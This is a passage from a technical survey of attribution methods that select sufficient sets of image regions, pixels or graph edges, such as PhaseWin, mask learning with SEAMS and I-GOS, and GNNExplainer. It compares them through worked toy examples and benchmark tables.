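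The assumption makes more sense for a search on G. In the dog example, the eyes form a block worth 6 and the collar a block worth 2. But PhaseWin searches F in its experiments, so the evidence for it has to come from its measured results.

### Measured results

*PhaseWin* tested several methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each network. The table compares PhaseWin with full greedy search, IG and IGOS++, which learns a mask by gradient descent. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text, and ResNet-101 is an ordinary image classifier. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

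| Method | CLIP: insertion | CLIP: deletion | CLIP: forward passes | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion | ResNet-101: forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.421 | 0.501 | not given | 0.506 | 0.335 | not given |
| IGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.415 | not given | 0.474 | 0.354 | not given |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |
| Full greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |

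PhaseWin performs nearly as well as full greedy search with about half the forward passes, and both perform much better than IG and IGOS++. Greedy search took fewer than 2,550 passes because the superpixel algorithm often returns fewer regions than requested.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison and also recorded backward passes and time per image.

| Method | CLIP: insertion | CLIP: deletion | CLIP: forward / backward passes | CLIP: seconds | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion |
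|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.356 | 0.160 | 80 / 80 | 1.5 | 0.148 | 0.052 |
| IGOS++ | 0.447 | 0.293 | 16,427 / 1,600 | 85.5 | 0.378 | 0.193 |
| LiMA | 0.744 | 0.093 | 1,660 / 0 | 8.8 | 0.654 | 0.057 |

IG is by far the fastest, and on ResNet-101 it does slightly better than LiMA at deletion. IGOS++ is slower than LiMA and does worse on both measures.

IG's results on ResNet-101 differ greatly between the two papers. Its insertion area is 0.51 in one and 0.15 in the other, and its deletion area is 0.33 and 0.05. This is probably because the tests insert and delete different units. *PhaseWin* adds up IG's pixel scores within each region and then inserts or deletes whole regions. If the other test handles pixels individually, deleting scattered pixels quickly ruins the picture, while inserting them reveals little. LiMA and PhaseWin results from different papers are therefore not directly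 comparable, even for the same network.

The region methods directly optimise nearly the same quantities that the curves measure, as Greedy PIG does in its own tests. Their large lead over IG is therefore only weak evidence about which parts of the photograph the network relied on.

PhaseWin saves the most passes when there are many regions. With fixed settings on Grounding DINO, going from 50 to 100 regions raised its average from 537 to 1,193 passes, while full greedy search went from 2,549 to 10,100. PhaseWin's shortcut works best when gains shrink. On Florence-2, where gains tended to grow, it saved only 14% with 50 regions, needing 2,184 passes compared with 2,548 for greedy search.

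Dividing an image into more regions doesn't necessarily give a better explanation. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of regions from 49 to 100 on ImageBind, LiMA's time per image rose from 20 to 158 seconds, but its insertion area stayed at about 0.75. In the three photographs where PhaseWin fell furthest behind greedy search, using fewer, larger regions nearly closed the gap, apparently because small regions had split up evidence that the network used together.

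PhaseWin can score slightly higher than full greedy search. On photographs where Grounding DINO had located the wrong object, PhaseWin with 100 regions had an insertion area of 0.505, compared with 0.498 for greedy search, and used less than a third of the passes. Postponing a region can occasionally avoid a choice that looks best at first but leads to a worse set.

For 2,000 photographs that CLIP misclassified, *PhaseWin* ran greedy search once for the class that CLIP predicted and once for the correct class. The highest probability reached while adding regions averaged 0.89 for the wrong class and 0.74 for the correct one. The same photograph can therefore contain one set of regions that strongly supports the wrong class and another that strongly supports the correct one. This can help with debugging by showing which regions lead the network away from the correct class. But a set that gives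 "cat" a high probability does not by itself explain a decision, since another set from the same photograph may do the same for "dog".

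## Learning a mask by gradient descent

Greedy methods add units a few at a time and never remove one, which is why they missed the best pair of sentences in the film review. Gradient descent instead adjusts every entry of the mask a little at each step, so an entry that shrinks early can still grow again later. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) proposed learning a mask this way for image classifiers in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*.

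Their approach relaxes the selection problem by allowing fractional masks and replacing the size limit k with a price λ on each unit. The problem becomes

maximise g(w) − λ·(w1 + w2 + … + wn), with every entry of w between 0 and 1.

Each step computes the gradient of g, subtracts λ from every component, moves the mask a short distance in the resulting direction and clips the mask's entries to the allowed range. After the last step, the user keeps either the units whose mask values exceed a threshold or the k units with the highest values.

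Fong and Vedaldi call this search for a sufficient set the preservation game. In their deletion game, they search for a necessary set by lowering the output while removing as little of the input as possible. The same relaxation works for graph edges and components of language models.

### The dog example with a price on each unit

With a penalty of 1 per unit, the best set in the dog example is an eye and the collar, {1,3}, which scores 8 − 2 = 6. All three units together score 5, one eye alone scores 5, and the two eyes score 4.

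Suppose the search starts from the full photograph, with every entry at 1. The collar's slope is 2 − 1 = 1, so its entry stays at 1. Each eye's slope is −1, because it adds nothing while the other eye is present but still incurs a penalty of 1. The entries for both eyes therefore fall together until they reach 0.83, where their slopes are zero. The score there is only 5.17, and rounding the entries keeps all three units.

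This point is a saddle. Raising or lowering both eyes' mask values together lowers the score, but raising one and lowering the other increases it. If noise puts the values at 0.85 and 0.81, their slopes are 0.14 and −0.10, so the gap widens until one value is 1 and the other is 0. A slightly random starting mask is enough to cause this, so which eye the mask keeps is random.

The penalty per unit controls the mask's size only indirectly. Above 2, the penalty exceeds what the collar adds, so the mask drops the collar. Above 6, it drops the remaining eye too. Some sizes may be impossible to get with any penalty. For the dog with four redundant eyes, a collar and a name tag, a penalty below 2 keeps three units and a penalty between 2 and 6 keeps one, so no penalty selects the best pair.

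The result also depends on the starting mask. In the street sign example, with a penalty of 1, a search from the empty mask misses the sign, as Sequential Gradient did. A search from the full mask keeps both halves of the sign but also keeps the lamp post, which is removed when the penalty is raised to 4.

Starting from the full mask also finds the best pair of sentences in the film review, {b,c}. With a penalty of 1, the slope is −0.5 for sentence a and 0 for b and c, so the mask value of a falls first. As it falls, b and c become more valuable, and the search ends with only those two kept. Starting from an empty mask, the value of a rises fastest, and the search stalls with a fully kept and b and c only partly kept.

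### Four ways to control the size

The sum of the mask entries is their L1 norm, so λ is the weight on an L1 penalty. The penalty is easy to compute, but λ is hard to set. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the network's output and the mask's area and smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no basis for choosing among them.

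Each term added to the loss brings another weight to tune. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network to produce masks using a loss with seven weighted terms. Some terms keep the classifier's output and internal activations close to the original, and others favour masks that are small, smooth and close to 0 or 1. For one photograph of a dog, heavy weights on area and smoothness leave a tiny patch, while lighter ones keep the whole animal. Both masks come from the same classifier, so a mask's size depends as much on the weights as on the classifier.

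An L1 penalty also rewards partial fading. Suppose the collar has its full effect of 2 on the output even when it is half faded. With a penalty weight of 1, a mask value of 0.5 scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while a value of 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. The optimal mask therefore fades the collar partway instead of keeping or removing it.

Fong and colleagues fix the area in advance instead. An *extremal perturbation* is the mask that gives the highest output among all sufficiently smooth masks of a given area. To enforce the area, they sort the mask entries from lowest to highest and penalise the squared distance to a target list of zeros followed by ones. For a mask that keeps two units out of three, the target is (0, 1, 1). The mask (1, 0, 1) has zero penalty because it matches the target after sorting. A mask with 0.67 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of 0.67, so the penalty also pushes entries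 towards 0 and 1.

The weight on this penalty needs little tuning because it only has to be large. However, the penalty can still lock in an early mistake. If the collar moves towards 0 first after a tie at the start, the penalty holds the two eyes at 1 and the search ends with the wrong pair. Fong and colleagues start the weight at 300 and double it twice during a run of 1,600 steps.

Each mask area needs its own optimization run. The smallest sufficient area is found by trying 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image and taking the first that reaches the original class score. The full sweep takes 9,600 steps. Below that smallest area, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones on 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The method was also applied to the 528 channels of one layer of GoogLeNet, where 25 channels were enough to reach the original class score in one example.

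The third way uses random gates that are often exactly open or closed. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, developed them to prune a network's weights during training. They wanted to penalise the number of nonzero entries (the L0 norm), which charges the same for a faint unit as for a complete one. This count has no useful gradient, but its expected value does if the gates are random. Their *hard concrete* gate has an adjustable location a, and each sample takes three steps:

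1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + a)/β), where the temperature β controls how closely s clusters around 0 and 1.
2. Stretch s from the range (0, 1) to a slightly wider one, such as (−0.1, 1.1).
3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

With a = 0 and β = 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gate values of 0, 0.5 and 1. A simple formula gives the probability that the gate is not fully closed, which is 0.77 here. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all units, and gradient descent adjusts each unit's location.

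If every gate were exactly 0 or 1, the expected output would be Owen's multilinear extension, so the dog example would have the same saddle at 0.83. Sampling noise would push the search off the saddle, but it also makes each gradient less precise. The user still has to choose λ, the temperature and the stretch.

A fourth option is to learn the area too. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Pixels Are Enough?* with a method called SEAMS, in which gradient descent adjusts the area budget α along with the mask. The loss includes a penalty of 2α, so area still has a weight, but they kept that weight at 2 for every network and output type they tested.

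| Control on size | What the user sets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Price per unit | Fractional entries, unpredictable size |
| Fixed area | The area, or a list of areas to try | A separate run for each area |
| Hard concrete gates | Price, temperature, stretch | Noisy gradients |
| Learned budget | Price on the budget | Final size not known in advance |

### Artefacts and smoothness

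With 50,176 free mask entries, the optimiser can change the network's output by creating patterns as well as by hiding pixels, because the boundary between kept and replaced pixels forms a pattern of its own. When Fong and Vedaldi ran the deletion game on a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In another photograph, the mask was supposed to delete a pole but put sharp marks in the sky instead. Both masks stopped the network from recognising the object without showing which part of it mattered.

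The method combines several remedies. The mask has only 28 × 28 entries, which are enlarged and blurred to cover the image. Random shifts of up to a few pixels at each step prevent the mask from depending on an exact alignment. The baseline is a blurred version of the image, because a constant colour creates sharper edges. A *total variation* term penalizes differences between neighbouring entries. In its simplest form, with absolute differences, a 2 × 2 block of kept pixels has a penalty of 8, while four isolated pixels have a total penalty of 16.

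Fong and colleagues build smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. They give each pixel the maximum of its neighbours' values, weighted by distance, which spreads out an isolated entry of 1 while leaving its centre at 1. Ordinary blurring would lower the centre, perhaps to 0.5. In practice they use a softened maximum, because an exact one passes a gradient to only one neighbour.

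Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect of these precautions on their own deletion method, I-GOS. Without the total variation penalty, the area under the deletion curve improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the area under the insertion curve fell from 0.52 to 0.37. One would expect this from artefacts, because removing those pixels readily destroys the prediction, but showing them alone does little to restore it.

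I-GOS also adds random noise to the image at each point where it computes a gradient. Without this noise, the insertion score fell to 0.42. On a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask learned with noise covered the full legs, while the mask learned without it was less complete. Qi and colleagues suggest that masking part of each leg may be enough to lower the network's confidence.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally gives sparser masks than the preservation game. The opposite happens in the dog example, because deletion has to remove both eyes while preservation needs only one. In photographs, it is apparently easier to damage the evidence for a class than to preserve enough of it. Artefacts may also help explain why deletion masks tend to be small.

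Smoothness favours compact regions even when the network uses something thin or scattered, such as an insect's legs. At a resolution of 28 × 28, each mask entry covers 64 pixels, so it cannot separate a leg from the background around it.

### Integrated gradients as the direction of descent

Gradient descent can get stuck when units are redundant. In the deletion game with the dog, if each removed unit adds a penalty of 2.5, the best choice is to remove both eyes, for a total of 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 8 for removing nothing. But at the full photograph, fading one eye slightly doesn't change the output because the other eye is still there, and the collar's slope of 2 is less than the penalty. Plain gradient descent therefore stays at the full photograph.

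I-GOS replaces the gradient of the output with an average of gradients along the line from the current mask to the empty one, usually at 20 points. In the example, these averages equal the IG scores, which are 3 for each eye and 2 for the collar. The eyes' scores now exceed the penalty of 2.5, so the eyes start to fade while the collar stays, and the search ends at the best solution. The method works because the output is known to be low at the baseline, so the optimiser only needs to find which units to move towards it.

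The penalties on area and smoothness still use ordinary gradients, so the combined direction is not the gradient of any stated objective. Qi and colleagues could not prove that the method converges, though they never saw it diverge. Because each direction takes a lot of computation, they try a large step first and shrink it until the objective falls enough.

At a mask resolution of 28 × 28, I-GOS reached a lower value of the objective than plain mask descent for all three sets of penalty weights tested. With the lightest penalties, the final loss was 0.22 for I-GOS and 0.33 for plain descent. Since both methods had the same objective, the difference shows that plain descent was stopping at worse solutions.

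On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the VGG19 network and full-resolution masks, the area under the insertion curve was 0.52 for I-GOS, 0.42 for plain mask descent and 0.26 for IG. With ResNet50, I-GOS took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 17 for plain mask descent, because it needed only about 13 steps. IG took less than a second. I-GOS usually failed when the network gave the class a probability below 0.01 or misclassified the image.

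The pixels in a deletion mask may not be enough to preserve the output on their own, so *iGOS++* (2020) learns two masks. It trains the deletion mask so that removing its pixels lowers the output, the insertion mask so that keeping only its pixels preserves the output, and the product of the two masks to do both. The method's smoothness penalty lets the mask change more freely where the image's colours change.

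### Sparse maps from MoreauGrad

An L1 penalty can also act on changes to the input instead of on a mask. Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, look for an input z near the original x that minimises

f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2ρ) + η‖z − x‖₁,

where f is the class score. The first term rewards lowering the score, the second keeps z close to x, and the third charges for the total size of the changes. The map is the difference z − x divided by ρ.

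After each gradient step, the method shrinks every change by a fixed amount, and any change smaller than that amount becomes zero. For a linear score with slopes of 6 and 2, a penalty of η = 3 gives map values of size 3 and 0. A group version does the same for blocks of neighbouring pixels. A larger η gives a sparser map, but the user has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

Zhang and Farnia prove that a small change to the input can cause only a limited change in the map, provided ρ stays below a threshold that depends on how sharply the score curves downwards. In their experiments on three image datasets, the maps changed less than those of other gradient methods when an attacker altered the image.

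This stability does not help find a sufficient set, because MoreauGrad describes how the network responds close to the original photograph. In the dog example, the limit on ρ is 1/6, and below it the best nearby input leaves both eyes unchanged. Without the sparsity penalty, the eyes get 0 and the collar gets a value of magnitude 2, as with gradient times input. The penalty can only shrink the collar's value.

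### How SEAMS works

SEAMS returns to the preservation game but changes both the mask and what replaces the removed pixels. Each pixel has an unrestricted number, initially 0, and the budget α starts at 0.25. Every step of the optimisation does the following:

1. **Softplus.** It converts each pixel's number ℓ into a positive one, log(1 + e^ℓ).
2. **Normalise.** It divides these values by their mean and multiplies them by α, so that they average α.
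3. **Clip.** It cuts values above 1 down to 1, which gives the mask M.
4. **Composite.** It blends three versions of the photograph, weighting the original by M, a distractor by the smaller of 1 − M and α, and a heavily blurred copy by whatever remains.
5. **Loss.** It makes small random changes to the composite, such as crops and rotations, runs the network, and computes the squared difference from the output on the original photograph. It then adds 2α.
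6. **Update.** It adjusts the pixels' numbers and α by gradient descent.

Suppose there are four pixels, α = 0.5, and the softplus values are 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which have a mean of 1. Normalising them to a mean of α gives 1.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and clipping reduces the first to 1. Raising one pixel's softplus value raises the mean and so lowers the other pixels' normalised values. This drives most mask entries close to 0 or 1 without a separate penalty.

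The distractor is the same photograph after strong distortions, including rotation, swirling and changes of colour. With α = 0.25, a fully removed pixel is one quarter distractor and three quarters blur. The distractor makes it harder for the mask to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring, while the blur keeps the rough layout of the scene.

The loss penalizes any change from the original output, including a higher class probability. If the probability on the full photograph is 0.6, a mask that raises it to 0.9 is penalized. By contrast, the masks of Suhail and colleagues can produce a higher class probability than the full image does.

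The output can also be a vector, such as an embedding, or the probability of a class other than the top one. For a photograph of a sundae, a vision transformer assigned probabilities of 0.47 to "ice cream" and 0.44 to "chocolate sauce". With each mask limited to about 1.5% of the image, the "ice cream" mask selected the white scoop and the "chocolate sauce" mask selected the brown drizzle.

In photographs with many strawberries or apples, SEAMS's masks concentrate on one or a few of the fruits, as a small sufficient set should when features are redundant.

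### Results on a vision transformer

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In a test called ROAD, they kept only the top 10% or 20% of pixels, filled in the rest with noisy estimates based on the kept pixels, and measured the probability of the target class. The table also gives the area under the insertion curve when an average colour replaces the missing pixels.

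| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Insertion area, average colour | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 80.2% | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| IG | 51.0% | 75.3% | 47.0 | 1.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 67.5% | 53.2 | about 22 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7% | 47.7% | 48.8 | 40.4 |

SEAMS does much better than the other methods at 10%, but the two older mask-learning methods do worse than IG. Learning a mask therefore does not always give better results than IG, even though it takes many times longer. The results were similar on a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, with 76.3% for SEAMS, 49.6% for IG, 45.1% for iGOS++ and 26.2% for extremal perturbations.

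The ranking of the methods depends on the test. With an average colour as the replacement, both older methods beat IG on insertion. When the ROAD test removes the most important pixels first, iGOS++ does best of the four, which fits its use of a deletion mask. When the test instead keeps the top pixels, over the full range from 10% to 90%, IG scores slightly higher than SEAMS (83.1 versus 80.2).

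A control experiment makes the scores at 10% harder to interpret. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random scatter of 10% of the pixels gave a class probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS, 28.3% for IG and 13.5% for a solid box in the centre. Scattered pixels do well because the test can reconstruct much of the picture by interpolating between them. This puts compact masks at a disadvantage, which probably partly explains the low score of extremal perturbations. It also means that the lead of SEAMS over IG is a poor measure of how much better its chosen pixels are.

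Testing the masks on a network that wasn't used to create them gives stronger evidence. Masks from ViT-S/16 gave a class probability of 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny with 10% of the pixels kept, compared with 43.9% for random pixels and 28.1% for IG. The masks evidently contain useful information about the object and do not merely exploit quirks of one network.

Whether a SEAMS mask is sufficient still depends on what fills the rest of the image. On ten photographs, the masks preserved an average class probability of 0.93 with a blurred fill, but 0.68 with a grey one. For one photograph of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 with blur to 0.34 with grey, so the kept pixels were enough only in combination with the blurred scene around them.

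### More steps, lower scores

The 49 seconds that SEAMS took per image paid for 500 steps, with four distractors per step and three separate masks, or 6,000 forward and backward passes. Trędowicz and colleagues also tried shorter runs on the first 100 images:

| Steps | Seconds per image | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 79.6% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| 200 | 20.0 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
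| 500 | 49.4 | 73.1% | 80.1% |

Running the optimiser for ten times as many steps lowered the score with 10% of the pixels kept by 6.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this to longer runs making the mask sparser, so that it ranks fewer pixels. After 2,000 steps on ViT-B/16, the average budget for a class probability was only 1.5% of the image. A test that keeps 10% therefore includes many pixels with mask values near zero, and the order of those pixels means little.

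This is a practical weakness of a learned budget for anyone who wants a set of a particular size. Stopping after 50 steps happened to suit a 10% set here, and it reduced the time to about four times that of IG. For other sizes, the user would have to adjust the penalty on α until the mask had roughly the right area, or fix the area from the start as Fong and colleagues do. The comparison includes no greedy or region-search method, so it doesn't show whether SEAMS would beat Greedy PIG with the same set size and number of gradient computations.

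## Selecting edges in an input graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper and each edge joins a paper to one that it cites. A *graph neural network* can predict a paper's subject from its text and from nearby papers in the graph, and a few of the graph's edges may be enough to explain the prediction.

### Messages and edge masks

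Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer of such a network into three steps:

1. **Message.** For each edge, the network computes a vector from the current representations of the two nodes.
2. **Aggregate.** For each node, it combines the messages from the node's neighbours, for instance by adding or averaging them.
3. **Update.** It combines the result with the node's own representation to get a new one.

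After three layers, information has travelled along at most three edges, so a node's output depends only on the part of the graph within three steps of it.

The network receives the edges as an *adjacency matrix*, which has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying an entry by a mask value of 0 removes the edge, and multiplying it by a value between 0 and 1 weakens the message passed along it. The natural baseline is the graph without the edge, so we don't have to choose a replacement such as grey or blur, as we do with images.

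Edges along a path depend on each other. Information from a paper two steps away has to cross two edges, so keeping one is useless without the other, as with the two halves of the street sign.

### Removing one edge changes the others

Many graph networks scale each message by the number of edges at a node. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, the message between nodes i and j has the weight 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), where d is a node's number of edges and the 1 stands for a connection from the node to itself. Suppose a node has three neighbours with no other edges. Each neighbour's message to it has a weight of 1/√8, or 0.35. Removing one edge raises the other two weights to 1/√6, or 0.41, although those edges haven't changed.

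A simpler network shows how this affects selection. Suppose a node's output is the average of its three neighbours' values, 3, 1 and −1. With all three neighbours included, the output is 1.

| Neighbours kept | Output with the average recomputed | Output with the sum still divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 and −1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
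| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.33 |

If the network recomputes the average over the kept neighbours, maximising the output keeps only the neighbour valued 3, which triples the output. A larger size limit doesn't help, because adding any other neighbour lowers the average. Matching the original output with as few edges as possible keeps only the neighbour valued 1. But removing that neighbour from the full graph doesn't change the output, because the other two, 3 and −1, also average to 1. If the network still divides by the original number of neighbours, the neighbour valued 3 is the best single choice for both objectives.

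*Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) recommends that the mask affect both the filtering and the normalisation when a network uses edge weights to filter messages.

Recomputing the average can also break IG. If all three mask values equal t, the output is 1 for every t above zero, but the slope for a neighbour valued v is (v − 1)/(3t), which grows without limit as t approaches 0. The scores therefore change with the number of steps, from 2.40, 0 and −2.40 with 20 steps to 3.92, 0 and −3.92 with 200. A connection from the node to itself prevents this, because the network then never divides by zero. If the node has a value of 0 and includes itself in the average, the scores settle at 1.17, 0.25 and −0.67, which sum to the new output of 0.75.

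### Greedy PIG on citation graphs

Greedy PIG recomputes integrated gradients after each round of selection. Axiotis and colleagues applied it to three-layer graph convolutional networks, keeping the trained weights fixed. The baseline is an adjacency matrix of zeros, and the mask restores edges to it.

An undirected edge appears twice in the matrix, once for each direction, and the two entries can have different gradients. If the gradients are 4 and 2, for example, the algorithm might select only one direction and produce a directed graph, which the GCN was not built for. Axiotis and colleagues therefore average the gradient matrix with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), which gives both entries a gradient of 3.

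The experiment used three citation graphs, Cora, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, and measured the trained network's accuracy when it ran with only the selected edges. Greedy PIG could remove more than half the edges with negligible loss of accuracy. It preserved accuracy better than IG or random selection, including a random method that favoured edges between nodes with few connections. Earlier work had applied IG to molecules with at most 100 edges, so the experiment also shows that gradient-based selection can handle much larger graphs.

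However, a GCN can classify many papers without any edges, because each node's connection to itself preserves the paper's own features. On Cora, the plotted accuracies all lie between roughly 68% and 80%, even when very few edges remain. Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays stable, since removing misleading edges can correct some errors while removing useful ones causes others.

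### Explaining one node or compressing the whole graph

That experiment looked for one set of edges that works for all nodes, which may not include the edges that best explain a single prediction. In a graph of 10,000 papers, an edge that matters for only one paper changes the overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a compressed graph can omit it.

To explain one node, Axiotis and colleagues change G to measure that node's prediction. They allow only edges that connect to nodes already reached, so the selected subgraph grows outwards from the node. This avoids selecting distant edges whose information cannot reach the node, but it can miss a valuable distant paper if the first edge towards it looks useless.

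The Greedy PIG paper gives two examples from ogbn-arxiv, with the selected papers labelled by hand as strongly or less related to the central paper. When the central paper was about DeepWalk, a method for representing nodes as vectors, Greedy PIG mostly selected papers on similar methods. Random edges led to papers on subjects such as clinical text and course recommendation. These examples are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a paper can be closely related to the central one without affecting the network's prediction, and because they compare Greedy PIG only with random selection.

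### GNNExplainer: one mask per prediction

GNNExplainer (Ying et al.) learns a new edge mask for each prediction by gradient descent. It can also learn a mask over the nodes' features.

GNNExplainer starts from the mutual information between the prediction and the selected subgraph, which measures how much the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. Because the network is fixed, maximising this quantity means making the output as certain as possible when only the subgraph remains. But the network can be certain of the wrong class, so to explain a particular class, GNNExplainer instead minimises −log p, where p is the probability of that class on the masked graph. It adds penalties on the mask's size and on fractional entries, then drops edges with low mask values.

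This objective rewards raising the class probability, even above its original value. If the averaging node's output were the logit of the predicted class, GNNExplainer would favour the neighbour valued 3.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with known patterns. In one, they attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random graph and trained a network to identify each node's position in a house. They counted the edges of the house as the correct explanation. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than plain gradients and attention weights. The test assumes that the network uses the whole house, but it might recognise a roof from only a few of the edges.

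### Training a network to predict masks

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng et al., 2020) trains a second network to produce the masks. The method, PGExplainer, uses the representations of an edge's two nodes to predict how likely the edge is to belong in the explanation. To explain a prediction about a single node, it also uses that node's representation. PGExplainer uses the same network for every edge and example, so it can explain new predictions without further training.

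PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer on new examples, not counting the time to train the predictor. In the tests with known patterns, it improved on the best earlier method by up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification. It also has a different objective, which is to match the original probabilities of all classes. In the averaging example, this objective leads to choosing the neighbour valued 1.

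*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) also trains a predictor, but its method, GraphMask, makes a separate decision about each edge in each layer. An edge can therefore matter in the first layer and be unnecessary in the second. Training minimises the number of edges kept while holding the change in output within a tolerance.

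GraphMask replaces a dropped message with a learned vector instead of removing it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this because many edges may matter only for normalisation, and a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of those neighbours are removed. But the learned vector can itself help reproduce the output. In the averaging example, replacing all three messages with the value 1 gives the same output without keeping any edges.

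### Finding enough edges or all the edges used

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed a test in which the correct explanation is known. A central node has 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a network predicts whether one given colour is more common than another. The network has to count both colours, so the correct explanation contains every edge of those two colours. In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method selected.

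| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest set | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, a new mask for each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| IG | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, trained predictor | 98.8% | 100.0% |

If there are more black edges than blue ones, keeping a single black edge gives the same answer as keeping them all, and otherwise keeping no edges is enough. GNNExplainer and exhaustive search find these shortcuts because they use the final answer to choose edges, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call *hindsight bias*. GraphMask's predictor uses only information available at the edge's layer, and it has to learn a rule that works across many examples.

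A single black edge is a correct answer for subset selection because it is the smallest set that preserves the prediction. It is a poor answer only if the goal is to find every edge the network used.

The difference also appeared in a question-answering network. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges with a 0.4% loss in accuracy, and most of them were in the first of three layers. GNNExplainer gave that layer only 4.3% of its total score, and IG gave it 11.3%. Yet removing all the edges in the first layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. This supports GraphMask's result that the first layer mattered most, although it doesn't test the individual edges.

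### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that GNNExplainer often does little more than follow the sign of each edge's gradient. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if raising the value always increases the evidence for the predicted class, and 0 if raising it always decreases that evidence.

A simple alternative to GNNExplainer's mask gives 1 to edges with positive gradients and 0 to the rest. For a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, the average cosine similarity between the two masks was 0.998. For a four-layer network that predicts the distance to an infected node, it was 0.85. When networks classified whole graphs, almost all gradients changed sign as the mask values varied, so the theory applies less directly there.

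As a result, GNNExplainer pushes mask values towards 0 both for irrelevant edges and for edges that are evidence against a class, so the mask doesn't distinguish them. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class reveals the negative evidence. Edges with large and small positive gradients can also both end up near 1, which makes the mask a poor guide to the best k edges.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods using about two million explanations. For edges, they measured *pertinence* by deleting up to 100 in order of attribution, stopping if the prediction changed. They then repeated the deletions in random order and counted how often the method's order gave a lower output. The table gives their results for classifying nodes. A stability of 1 means that repeated runs give identical scores.

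| Method | Edge pertinence | Edges deleted before the prediction changes | Edge stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

A random order should score about 0.5 on pertinence, but ties count as failures, so GraphMask's 0.43 doesn't prove it is worse than random. The number of deletions also varied widely between datasets, so the gap between IG and GNNExplainer on that measure is unconvincing.

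Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to their lack of access to the network's internals. That seems unlikely for GNNExplainer, which learns its mask from the network's gradients. He and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse on some real datasets because it is insensitive to the size of those gradients, which is a more plausible explanation here too. GraphMask's changing scores and run times of several seconds suggest that the benchmark retrained it for each explanation. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well a predictor trained across many examples would do.

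For most graph tasks, Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input. On a task where the model predicts numerical values for nodes, it took about 0.02 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.93 for IG, 2.44 for GNNExplainer and 7.89 for GraphMask. The benchmark excludes PGExplainer because methods had to score both edges and node features, and it doesn't include Greedy PIG. Like other deletion tests, the benchmark favours necessary sets.

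*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tests both properties on the 10% of edges within two steps of a node that have the highest gradient scores. It measures how far confidence falls when those edges are removed and how well those edges alone preserve the prediction. The score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either is low. The paper warns against assuming that edges highlighted by gradients are faithful without such a test.

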